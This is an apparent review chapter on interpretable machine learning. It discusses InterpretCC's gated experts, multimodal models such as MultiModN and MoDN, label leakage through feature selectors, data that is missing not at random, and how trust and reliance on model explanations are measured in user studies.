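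Training is difficult when each group must be either used or ignored, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the prediction unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. Swamy and colleagues therefore train with soft masks, which give every group some weight, and switch to hard masks afterwards. They also describe a variant that makes hard choices when computing the prediction but uses the soft values to update the model's parameters.

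Suppose an invented model predicts a student's chance of passing and has experts for videos, quizzes and study schedule, with outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. With soft weights of 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36, the prediction is 0.64. If the hard mask removes the quizzes and the software rescales the other weights to add up to 1, they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the prediction is

0.6 · 0.8 + 0 · 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.68

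The model in use can therefore differ slightly from the one that training optimised.

The explanations can be very short. For one student predicted to fail, feature gating used only the time between attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems. In another, group routing used only "proactivity", which covers how many videos from later weeks a student had watched and how long after release they opened the lectures. Swamy and colleagues showed explanations like these to 56 teachers.

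### Accuracy on eight datasets

Swamy and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary neural network. The table shows balanced accuracy for the four courses and accuracy for the rest, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing course | 82.81% | 90.75% | 84.90% |
| Geomatics course | 72.96% | 71.92% | 81.58% |
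| Water treatment course | 73.93% | 82.89% | 78.34% |
| African cities course | 74.90% | 77.80% | 72.08% |
| Breast cancer | 89.70% | 78.19% | 94.85% |
| News topics | 89.93% | 85.72% | 90.35% |
| Film review sentiment | 91.12% | 88.21% | 91.75% |
| Synthetic data | 86.67% | 89.51% | 89.47% |

Feature gating was ahead on four datasets and behind on four, with its worst result on breast cancer. Group routing was ahead on seven. Feature gating also beat a neural additive model by 5.6 to 9.8 points on the four courses.

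The table somewhat overstates how well group routing does on the courses, because it shows the best of the three groupings for each course, and these average 79.2%. When a single grouping is used for all four courses, GPT-4's averages 78.0%, the one based on learning patterns 77.1% and the one based on research papers 75.1%. The ordinary network averages 76.2%. So routing by group lost little accuracy, but a university that had to pick one grouping in advance should expect a smaller gain than the table suggests, or none.

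Swamy and colleagues call a result comparable when its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the ordinary network. With only three runs, these intervals are wide, so results can count as comparable despite real differences. The breast cancer results also rest on few patients. A tenth of the 569 cases is 57, so the 11.5-point loss amounts to about seven patients per run and the 5.2-point gain to about three. The ordinary network was also not a strong baseline on this dataset. Chatterjee and colleagues' random forest reached 94% on a version of the data with only ten features.

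### Short explanations and known answers

On the courses, feature gating used about 10% of the 45 features for each student. It used 39.7% of the features for breast cancer and 59.8% of the words in film reviews, which average only seven words.

The explanations can get longer as more data come in. In a separate experiment on the signal processing course, which started with 97 features, versions with different penalties used an average of 2 to 13 features after four weeks and 21 to 38 after six. These versions reached balanced accuracies of 92% to 94%, about the same as the ordinary network, but a teacher probably wouldn't find a list of 38 features concise.

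To test faithfulness, Swamy and colleagues used synthetic data from the OpenXAI benchmark, in which the important features are known. The data contain 5,000 cases in five clusters, each with its own set of important features. Feature gating identified these features with 94.8% accuracy and group routing with 89.5%, compared with 87.4% for the neural additive model and 85.8% for a self-explaining network that used the features as its concepts. In pairwise rank agreement, where unrelated rankings average 50%, the four models scored between 70% and 75%. Most of these differences are too small to separate the models, since nearly all the confidence intervals overlap.

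The known answers list the features that influence the outcome within a cluster. A gate also uses features to assign each case to a cluster, and the list may not include them. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the explanation leaves out a feature the gate relied on.

### Names that don't fit and experts that can't be read

Group routing depends on people choosing sensible groups and naming them correctly. On the news data, the gate used the "Language" expert 18,335 times, more often than most others. Swamy and colleagues suspect that this expert collects words that fit none of the Dewey classes well. A reader who sees that an article about business activated "Language" would be misled by the name.

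The breast cancer groups have a similar problem. Swamy and colleagues describe the 30 features as ten measurements for each of three cell nuclei and give each nucleus an expert. But the dataset's public documentation describes them as the average, standard error and largest values of ten measurements over all the nuclei in an image. If the groups follow the order of the columns, the expert for "Cell 3", which received the highest weights, takes the largest values as input. The model can still predict well, but its weights would lead a doctor to look for one particular cell when the features summarize all the nuclei.

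Even when an expert is named correctly, the reader learns from the name only which features it used. Swamy and colleagues hold that a black-box expert doesn't reduce interpretability, because the explanation is about features. Knowing the features is enough for a teacher who wants to know where to look. But the teacher can't learn from the name "proactivity" whether late viewing lowered a student's prediction, or by how much. They could read both from a curve in an additive model.

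The expert is easier to examine than the whole network because it is small. It takes eight numbers as input, two features over four weeks, so software could compute exact Shapley values from only 256 subsets. But someone would again have to choose a baseline, and explainers would still disagree, though on a smaller scale.

### The gate reads everything

Swamy and colleagues say that their models support explanations of the form "because and only because" a case belongs to certain categories. They told teachers that the model "only used these features to make the prediction". That description is true of the experts but not of the gate, which takes all the features as input before it hides some of them.

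The invented student shows why this matters. The gate gave no weight to quizzes, and the model predicted a 68% chance of passing from videos and study schedule. Now suppose that only the student's quiz results change. The experts for videos and schedule still produce 0.8 and 0.5, because they never see the quizzes, and we can assume that the quiz expert still produces 0.3. But the gate does see the quizzes, and its weights could move from (0.6, 0, 0.4) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). The prediction is then

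0 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.40

The model now predicts a fail, although quizzes played no part according to the explanation. This follows from the equations; Swamy and colleagues did not observe it. A less dramatic change can have a similar effect. If better quiz results shifted the weights to (0.7, 0, 0.3), the prediction would rise to 0.71, while the explanation would still list only videos and schedule.

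Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme version of this problem in methods that train a feature selector and a predictor together. They used one such method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor saw only that pixel, yet it identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't contain enough information for that. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. For example, choosing a pixel in the top left corner could signal a seven.

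To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model on images with randomly hidden pixels, so that it could not learn the code. When they gave it the pixels L2X had chosen, its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. In the same kind of check on recognising an enlarged heart in chest x-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

They also proved that these methods tend to omit features that only determine which other features matter. In their example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more useful for predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A selector can use the troponin value to select the heart scan, then leave troponin out of the explanation. On artificial data with one such feature, methods that trained both parts together included it in only 24% to 62% of cases,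 although it mattered in all of them.

InterpretCC also trains its gate and experts together and discourages the use of many features, so its gate could encode the prediction in its selection in the same way. For a pass-or-fail prediction, the gate would need only two groups, choosing one to signal "pass" and the other to signal "fail". Jethani and colleagues' study predates InterpretCC and doesn't show that this happens there.

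An experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that the hidden features can matter. They reduced the signal processing data to the features that the gate had activated and used the same design again. With four weeks of data, balanced accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%, but with six weeks it fell from 92.7% to 78.8%. The missing features may have helped the gate to choose, or the experts may have needed them for a few students. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

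Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on randomly hidden features, independently of the selector, so that the selector cannot encode the prediction in its choice of features. Their method, REAL-X, included the deciding feature in every case. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8% in normal use and 86.7% in the independent check. On the artificial data, up to 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for the similar method INVASE.

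Developers could also make the gate readable, as Ismail and colleagues did. On the retail data, replacing the neural gate with a readable one raised the error of the tree experts by 50%, from 548 to 821, but on the time series it barely raised the error. A university that keeps a neural gate can at least change the wording of its explanations to "The prediction was computed from these two features, which the model selected using all 45." This is accurate and lets the teacher know that the other 43 may have mattered too.

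## Modular models that combine images, text and tables

A hospital patient may have a chest x-ray, a doctor's notes and a table of blood values. Each type of input is called a modality. A model that uses several modalities has to combine them at some point, and how it does so determines whether a doctor can later find out what the x-ray contributed to a prediction.

### How joining the inputs hides their contributions

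Many multimodal models use parallel fusion. A separate network, called an encoder, turns each modality into a list of numbers. The software joins the lists end to end into one long vector, and a final network, the decoder, makes the prediction:

prediction = decoder([image numbers, text numbers, table numbers])

Decoders usually have hidden layers, whose units respond to mixtures of numbers from all the modalities. The effect of the image then depends on the text, and the model never produces a prediction from the image alone. If the decoder only added up weighted numbers, anyone could split the sum into an image part, a text part and a table part.

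Late fusion gives each modality its own model and combines only their predictions. This keeps the contributions separate, but the models can't use relationships between modalities, such as when a shadow on an x-ray matters only if the notes include a fever.

*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) compares its design with the parallel fusion used in HAIM, a hospital model by Luis Soenksen and colleagues. HAIM's AUROC (also called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) was on average 6% to 33% better than that of single-modality models. But HAIM needed a separate model for every task and every combination of inputs, and its developers had to estimate each modality's contribution afterwards with Shapley values.

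### When a missing test becomes a clue

Many patients lack at least one type of input. In the hospital data used by *MoE-Health* (2025), only 37.4% of admissions had them all. Parallel fusion needs a vector of fixed length, so developers either discard incomplete cases or fill the gaps with a neutral value such as zero, which a network can easily learn to recognise.

Missing inputs can mislead a model because doctors don't order tests at random. They may not order a scan for someone who seems only mildly ill, so a missing scan is evidence of mild illness. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. A model that has learned this pattern may underestimate how ill patients are at a clinic that has no scanner.

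Suppose that 100 of 200 patients have an enlarged heart, and that notes are missing for 80 of the 100 healthy patients. A rule that predicts "healthy" when notes are missing and "enlarged heart" otherwise is right for 180 patients without reading anything. If another hospital with the same mix of patients lacks notes for 80 of those with an enlarged heart instead, the rule is right for only 20.

Missing data is sometimes informative. In data from an online course, a student with no quiz records for a week had attempted no quizzes, so Swamy and colleagues entered zeros. A model should use missing data as information only if it will mean the same thing where people use the model.

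### Updating a prediction one step at a time

MultiModN uses sequential fusion, which adds one modality at a time. It extends a model for children's clinics that Trottet, Vogels and colleagues (2023) describe in *Modular Clinical Decision Support Networks (MoDN)*. MoDN keeps a list of numbers, the state, that summarises what it knows about a patient. Every patient starts with the same state, and each question has its own small encoder that updates the state with the answer:

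sₜ = Encoderₜ(sₜ₋₁, answerₜ)

probability of diagnosis d after t answers = Decoder_d(sₜ)

Each diagnosis has a decoder that can predict from the state after any question. Training penalises wrong predictions at every step, so that the early ones are useful too. It also penalises the squared size of each change in the state, ‖sₜ − sₜ₋₁‖², to limit changes that the answer doesn't require. The software skips the encoder for any question that wasn't asked.

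Trottet and colleagues tested MoDN on 3,192 children under five with fever in Dar es Salaam. The data came from an electronic questionnaire that varied its questions from child to child, which produced more than 200 different sets of answered questions. MoDN's F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.749 over eight diagnoses. Logistic regression scored 0.651 and an ordinary neural network 0.620, both with missing answers replaced by average values. MoDN was no better than these models at predicting malaria, a diagnosis that depends largely on a single rapid test.

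A clinic that acquires a new test can train an encoder for it and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so predictions for patients without the test stay the same. In a simulation where two sites shared only 60% of their features, a model extended this way did as well as one trained on both sites' pooled data.

MultiModN has one encoder per modality instead of one per question. It uses the encoders in a fixed order but can skip any of them, so a single model with four modalities handles all 16 combinations of present and missing inputs. Several decoders, one for each task, can read the same state.

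### A modality's own contribution and the running prediction

MultiModN gives two explanations. The first is the contribution of a modality used alone, either for one patient or averaged over many. To calculate it, the software applies only that modality's encoder to the starting state and subtracts the starting prediction from the resulting prediction. The second is the running prediction, the probability after each modality. Both explanations come from the model's own outputs, so they don't require a second model that imitates the first.

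In the hospital data, text had the largest contribution when used alone. The text came from notes on echocardiograms (ultrasounds of the heart), and both tasks were about enlargement of the heart or the area around it, so the notes may have nearly stated the answer. A doctor would want to know this but couldn't learn it from a high score for "text".

Swamy and colleagues show the running prediction for a patient who had neither condition. The starting state strongly predicted both, because it reflected how common they were in the training data. A doctor needs to see this starting value, since it works like the baseline in an attribution method. At a hospital where the conditions are rarer, the model's starting predictions would be too high for most patients.

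The size of each step is also meaningful only if the probabilities are accurate throughout the consultation. Trottet and colleagues found that MoDN's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, but they report this only for predictions made after the model had received all the available answers.

### Performance on ten tasks

Swamy and colleagues compared MultiModN with parallel fusion on three datasets:

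| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 921 patients | Chest x-rays, echocardiogram notes, measurements over time, demographic data | Enlarged heart; enlargement of the central chest area |
| Online course | 5,611 students | Quiz activity, video activity | Passing, dropping out, next week's performance |
| Weather | 1,866 stations | Location, air, wind, land, rain | Temperature after 1, 3 and 30 days; humidity; visibility |

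Only the hospital data combine images, text and tables. The course and weather inputs are groups of measurements, much like the groups in InterpretCC's group routing.

Both models received the same inputs, and MultiModN performed about as well as parallel fusion on all ten tasks. Parallel fusion's balanced accuracy was 75% and 69% for the two diagnoses, 92% for passing the course and 87% for dropping out. Training one MultiModN for all the tasks in a dataset did not noticeably reduce its performance. However, the hospital comparison could easily have missed a small loss because each test included only about 92 of the 921 patients.

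A second experiment compared MultiModN with a transformer that uses parallel fusion. MultiModN was significantly better in 7 of 20 comparisons and slightly worse in 2, and the confidence intervals overlapped in the other 11. But the transformer's balanced accuracy was 50% on both diagnoses, no better than guessing, so beating it on those tasks shows little about how MultiModN compares with a well-trained transformer.

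### Reversing the pattern of missing data

To test the effect of missing data, Swamy and colleagues removed one modality from up to 80% of the hospital patients in one class, for example only those without the condition. After training, they tested the models on patients with the opposite pattern of missing data. At 80%, parallel fusion's AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.385, worse than guessing, while MultiModN's performance fell by only about 10%.

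In the invented example, the rule based only on whether notes are missing has an AUROC of 0.90 before the reversal and 0.10 after it. Parallel fusion's AUROC of 0.385 suggests that it relied heavily on which data were missing but also used the data that were present.

MultiModN's advantage depends on the reversal. Even after training on the biased data, the two models did not differ significantly when the test patients had complete data or when data were missing at random. Swamy and colleagues also tried every combination of the four modalities on both diagnoses, for a total of 30 experiments, and again found no significant differences. MultiModN should offer a smaller benefit to hospitals whose patterns of missing data differ less drastically than in this test.

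Skipping an encoder doesn't completely remove the clue either, because an encoder for notes learns only from patients who have notes. In the invented example, 100 of those 120 patients are ill, or 83%, compared with half of all patients. Trottet and colleagues argue that separate modules can't detect patterns of missing data across features, but the encoder can still learn to raise the prediction whenever it is used, whatever the notes contain. After the reversal, only 20 of the 120 patients with notes are ill, so raising the prediction would be a mistake. This problem follows from the design and may explain part of the 10% loss, but Swamy and colleagues did not test for it.

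### Credit depends on the order

The running prediction has a different problem when modalities contain overlapping information. Suppose a model starts at 0.50 for a patient. It predicts 0.70 from the image alone, 0.70 from the text alone and 0.75 from both, in either order. Whichever comes first gets +0.20 and the second gets +0.05. A doctor who sees the image first would conclude that the text hardly mattered, although the text alone would have raised the prediction as much as the image did.

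The other ways of assigning credit give different answers for the same patient:

| Explanation | Image | Text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modality used alone | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| Running prediction, image first | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| Running prediction, text first | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.25 |
| Full prediction minus the prediction without the modality | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley values) | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.25 |

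The prediction rose by 0.25, but the contributions measured with each modality alone add up to 0.40 because both include the shared information. These contributions can also miss an effect entirely: if neither modality changed the prediction alone but both together raised it to 0.90, both contributions would be zero.

All five rows use only four predictions, so a developer could show the doctor those four numbers instead of choosing a row. Four modalities would need 16 predictions, which is still manageable. Unlike most explainers, MultiModN can leave out a modality without anyone choosing a replacement value.

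However, the predictions from incomplete inputs may be unreliable. All 921 patients had all four modalities, so during training the last encoder would always have received a state that the first three had already updated. To measure the last modality's own contribution, the software applies the last encoder directly to the starting state, which this encoder did not receive during training. The result may partly reflect the unfamiliar state, just as a deletion test may partly reflect an impossible input.

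### Training with shuffled inputs

One way to deal with this is to train the encoders in random order. Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) do so in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, using records of children's visits to clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda. Their model, FedMoDN, is a version of MoDN that clinics can train together without sharing patient records. It uses 30 clinical features and no images or free text.

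FedMoDN's advantage over an ordinary network trained in the same way grew from 4% with complete test data to 22% when the researchers hid 70% of the features. A version trained with a fixed order matched the shuffled version on complete data, but its performance fell sharply once features were missing, and at moderate to high rates of missing data it did worse than the ordinary network. MultiModN also uses a fixed order, so it may have the same weakness, although a model with four modalities has far fewer combinations to handle than one with 30 features. The teams behind the two models overlap, so the study is not an independent test of the approach.

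The study also checked the explanations against what was partly known about how the diagnoses were made. They came from a decision algorithm that relies on haemoglobin for anaemia and a malaria test for malaria. At one clinic with few cases of either, FedMoDN relied on these two features, while a model trained only on that clinic's data gave weight to neck stiffness and age. Staff who saw the local model's explanations would have had good reason not to use it.

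Other researchers also plan to use MoDN. The study protocol *Measurement-Based Mental Health Care for Adolescents in Africa* (2026) describes a questionnaire in which the model would update the probability of each diagnosis after every answer.

### Where the explanation stops

MoDN can show a clinician the effect of a single question because each question has its own encoder. MultiModN's explanations show only the effect of a whole modality. "Image: +0.20" doesn't show which part of the x-ray raised the prediction, or whether the model responded to the heart or to a label in the corner.

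MultiModN's encoders received lists of numbers that other networks, trained in advance, had produced from the hospital patients' x-rays and notes. Swamy and colleagues did this so that both models would start from the same inputs and differ only in how they combined them. But it means that black boxes did most of the processing of the images and text. A doctor who wanted to know which parts of an x-ray or note mattered would need a post-hoc explainer for those networks, and such explainers can disagree.

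The state is also limited by its fixed size. It held 50 numbers for the hospital data and 20 for the other datasets, and Swamy and colleagues expect such a state to fill up as modalities and tasks are added.

### Newer models with visible weights

Several later designs show how much weight each modality received. *SimMLM* (2025) has one expert per modality and a gate that weights the experts. In one example with brain scans, when the scan taken with a contrast agent was missing, the gate shifted weight to the same type of scan without the agent. Doctors do the same, although nobody had trained the gate to do it.

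Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, give interactions their own weights. Their model for intensive care combines laboratory and other measurements, clinical notes and chest x-rays through ten routes. Three routes use one modality each, six update one modality with information from another, and one combines all three. The model adds up the routes for each patient and each outcome:

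decision = Σ over routes of weight · strength · content

The routes' weights add up to 1. Each route's strength shows how active it is for the patient, and its content is a list of numbers. If the x-ray is missing, the software switches off every route that uses it and rescales the weights of the remaining four. Developers can use the same step to check how much a prediction depends on the x-ray.

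A doctor can see from these weights whether the model combined the notes with the x-ray, which MultiModN's running prediction doesn't show separately. But a large weight doesn't show whether a route raised or lowered the predicted risk, because that depends on what the route contains. The mixed routes also contain information from single modalities. For example, the route that updates the measurements with the notes starts from the measurements, so the model could move weight between this route and the one for measurements alone with little effect on the prediction. Additive models have the same ambiguity between single-feature curves and pair terms.

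Other models that are meant to be interpretable still fill in missing inputs. *IDF-Net* diagnoses colorectal cancer from endoscopy, CT and tissue images, and its gate adjusts how the model combines them. To simulate a missing image, its developers passed an all-zero image through the usual encoder. The model's AUC fell to about 0.93 without the tissue images. But if some training patients had lacked these images for reasons related to their illness, the model could have learned to use the blank image to help make its diagnosis.

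*MuteBench* (2026) compared six fusion models, including mixtures of experts but no sequential fusion, on nine clinical datasets with missing inputs. The rankings depended on the design and the dataset, so a hospital can't assume that the most robust model in one study will be the most robust on its own patients.

Adding modalities doesn't always help. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) predicted the survival of patients with lung or kidney cancer. Adding images and gene activity to the clinical data brought only small and inconsistent improvements, and the results usually varied more. The extra modalities helped more when the researchers hid the cancer's stage, which is normally among the most informative clinical features. A hospital that already records the stage should therefore test a table-only model first. If it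 predicts about as well as one that uses every modality, an additive model may be enough, and doctors could then read a curve for each feature instead of one number for each modality.

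## How trust in an explanation is measured

A doctor who can read a curve showing how each blood value affects a model's prediction may still follow the model when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. To find out whether an explanation prevents these errors, researchers have to study people. They can ask participants how much they trust the model, test whether participants can predict its output, or record what participants do with its advice. An explanation that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

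### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can have one without the other. A teacher who has no time to check a model's advice may follow it even though she distrusts the model, while a colleague who trusts the model may overrule it for a student he knows well. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, namely whether it deserves trust.

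Jacovi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust requires the user to be vulnerable and able to anticipate the impact of the model's decisions. The user trusts the model to uphold a contract, which may be explicit or implicit. For example, a university might expect nine out of ten predictions of failure to be right, or expect the model to ignore nationality. Someone can trust a model to uphold one of these contracts and not the other.

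Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If a teacher trusts an accurate model because the university's logo is on the screen, that trust is appropriate but not warranted, since the teacher would have trusted a bad model just as much. This suggests that researchers can test explanations by secretly replacing the model with a worse one and checking whether trust falls.

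Jacovi and colleagues write that warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its observable behaviour. A record of past predictions provides evidence about behaviour, while an explanation is supposed to provide evidence about reasoning, but does so only if it is faithful.

The vulnerability condition is hard to meet in many experiments because participants often judge imaginary cases for a small payment and lose little if they follow bad advice. Their answers may not show how a teacher would behave when a real student's place is at risk.

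### Asking people

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used questionnaire about trust in automated systems. It has twelve statements, some favourable and some unfavourable, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Hoffman and colleagues later proposed scales for explainable AI that separate trust in the system from satisfaction with the explanation. The two can differ, because a clear and complete explanation may convince someone that the model is no good.

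Questionnaires are quick, and they record attitudes that behaviour doesn't always reveal. But whether a trust score is desirable depends on how accurate the model is. An average of 6 out of 7 is a problem if the model is inaccurate.

Stated trust is also only loosely related to what people do. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's answers about relying on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The same answers correlated at only 0.26 with how often people used the explanations.

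People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system. Perhaps they checked the evidence because they doubted the system, or began to doubt it once they checked. Either way, a careful user may report low reliance, so an explanation that raises reported reliance is not necessarily better.

### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also ask people to predict the model's output for a new case. This question has a right answer, and it tests whether people have learned how the model behaves. In a small study by Ismail and colleagues, people predicted the outputs of a readable mixture of experts better than those of a neural network with SHAP explanations.

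Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, did not find such a clear advantage for readable models. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, using readable models and black boxes in two areas of public policy. People understood the black boxes as well as the readable models. However, explainers often disagree about which feature is most important, which complicates the second task.

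Even people who can predict a model's output may not notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction.

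People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large error on an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

The price experiment is a warning about readable models, but it doesn't contradict the pneumonia example, in which doctors found a dangerous asthma term by reading the model. Those doctors knew the subject and were examining the whole model, whereas the experiment's participants were estimating the price of one apartment after another. A hospital might therefore benefit more from having experts inspect a readable model before anyone uses it than from showing the model's terms with every prediction.

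### Recording what people do with advice

To measure reliance, researchers often ask for an answer before and after the person sees the model's advice. If the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

Suppose a teacher expects a student to get 50 points, the model predicts 70, and the teacher changes the estimate to 60. The weight is 10/20 = 0.5, so the teacher moved halfway to the model's prediction. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

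The weight doesn't show whether the teacher was right to change the estimate, because it is 0.5 whether the student scores 70 or 50. It is also unreliable when the teacher's first estimate is close to the model's. If the model predicts 70 and the teacher moves from 69 to 72, the weight is 3. If the teacher starts at 70, the formula divides by zero.

For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is the switching rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. Some researchers instead count how often the final answer matches the model's. That figure includes cases where the person agreed with the model from the start, so it can be high even if everyone ignores the advice. Neither measure distinguishes good advice from bad.

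### Ana, Ben and appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that separates good advice from bad. It has two parts:

relative AI reliance = switches to the model's right answer / cases in which the person starts wrong and the model is right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases in which the person starts right and the model is wrong

Suppose two teachers, Ana and Ben, each initially disagree with a model about 45 students. For each teacher, the model is right about 30 of those students and the teacher is right about the other 15.

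| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right (of 30) | 24 | 15 |
| Switches when the model is wrong (of 15) | 9 | 3 |
| Switching rate | 73% | 40% |
| Right answers at the end | 30 | 27 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 80% |

Ana follows the model more often and ends with more right answers. But she rejects only 6 of the 15 bad recommendations, while Ben rejects 12. Someone who looked only at switching rate or final accuracy would prefer Ana and miss this weakness.

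Ana would have ended with the same 30 right answers if she had followed the model every time, so her own judgement added nothing overall. Ben is slightly better at telling good advice from bad. He switches 30 percentage points more often when the model is right than when it is wrong, compared with 20 points for Ana. He still ends with fewer right answers because he switches too rarely.

Which teacher does better depends on the model. If p is the share of disagreements in which the model is right, Ana ends with more right answers when

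0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 4/7, or about 57%, and in the example p is 67%. With a weaker model, Ben would do better even if neither teacher changed their habits. The harm each kind of error does also matters. If following a bad recommendation means a student loses a place on the programme, the university may prefer Ben even though he makes three more mistakes.

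A person who ignores the content of the advice and switches at random with probability q has a relative AI reliance of q and a relative self-reliance of 1 − q, which add up to 100%. Ana's add up to 120% and Ben's to 130%. An explanation that helps people recognise bad advice should raise this sum, while one that only makes them more compliant raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance.

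The measure leaves out cases where the person and the model agree at first, even though both may be wrong and an explanation might have revealed the mistake. Such cases are easy to overlook because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, people may examine reasoning less closely when they agree with the conclusion. The measure also requires researchers to know the right answers and to collect each person's first answer, which people in everyday work may never write down.

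Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of trust and reliance measures, finds three main ways of classifying the outcomes and little agreement on whether they are valid across subjects. If someone starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and switches, the outcome is "correct AI reliance" in one classification and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A reader who compares studies of over-reliance therefore has to check what each study counted.

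### Do explanations improve reliance?

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanation styles using the two-part measure. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they listed only features. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The intervals are wide, and the two comparisons use different reference groups. Still, the pattern resembles the difference between Ben and Ana, because examples made people more willing to accept good advice but less able to resist bad advice.

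*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether people use advice better when they see it separately for each modality, a question raised by the modular models in the previous section. Participants saw either one combined recommendation or recommendations split by modality, with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was combined and by 3.8 points when it was split.

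These gains don't show that people became better at recognising bad advice. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

An explanation can improve the overall score just by making people follow the model more often, if the model is usually right. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and an explanation makes people follow both good and bad advice 5 percentage points more often. The share of appropriate decisions rises by 4 points from the good advice and falls by 1 point from the bad, a net gain of 3. The same explanation would lower the score if the model were usually wrong.

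When the advice was split by modality, people corrected wrong advice measurably less often. So a hospital can't assume that doctors will catch more errors because a model shows them separate contributions from the x-ray and the notes.

According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that explanations in ordinary language that support a prediction cause over-reliance, because people tend to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, hypothesizing that this would reduce unjustified rejection of the model's advice without an equal increase in over-reliance. The system would need to estimate the user's trust from moment to moment.

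Explanations can also create trust that a model doesn't deserve. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then produced explanations that closely matched its predictions but cited correlated features instead. People with relevant expertise who saw these explanations were more willing to trust the model. Such an explanation would count as a success on a trust questionnaire. The study also supports Rudin's warning that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons.

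Meta-analyses have found little overall benefit from explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites one in which people made decisions about equally well with and without explanations of the model's advice. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. An average near zero can combine helpful and harmful cases, so a particular explanation may still help with a particular task, but a developer who claims this benefit needs to test for it.

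### Professors choose between LIME, SHAP and a decoy

Four EPFL studies tested explanations of the course models with teachers, researchers and students. The research group also developed some of the methods it tested, so it had a stake in the results.

Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 university educators in science and engineering for *Trusting the Explainers*. They used the first five interviews to improve the questions, so the results come from the other 21. Ten of those 21 compared two versions of a programming course, one taught partly in a classroom and one online. The other eleven compared online courses in numerical analysis and geomatics.

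The educators first named the features they expected to matter most. They then saw three charts for each course, labelled only M1, M2 and M3. One came from LIME, one from SHAP, and the third was a decoy. The researchers made the decoy by taking a counterfactual explanation and swapping its indicators of passing and failing. They shuffled the labels between courses and asked each person which chart they trusted most.

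| Course | LIME | SHAP | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in a classroom | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The decoy received 12 of the 42 choices, or 29%. Random choice would have given it about 33%, so its deliberate errors hardly deterred people from choosing it.

Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses. About four would have done so by chance, given how popular each method was for each course. The labels were hidden, so nobody could knowingly stay with one method. The educators seem to have judged each chart by its content, without a lasting preference for the way LIME or SHAP presents its results.

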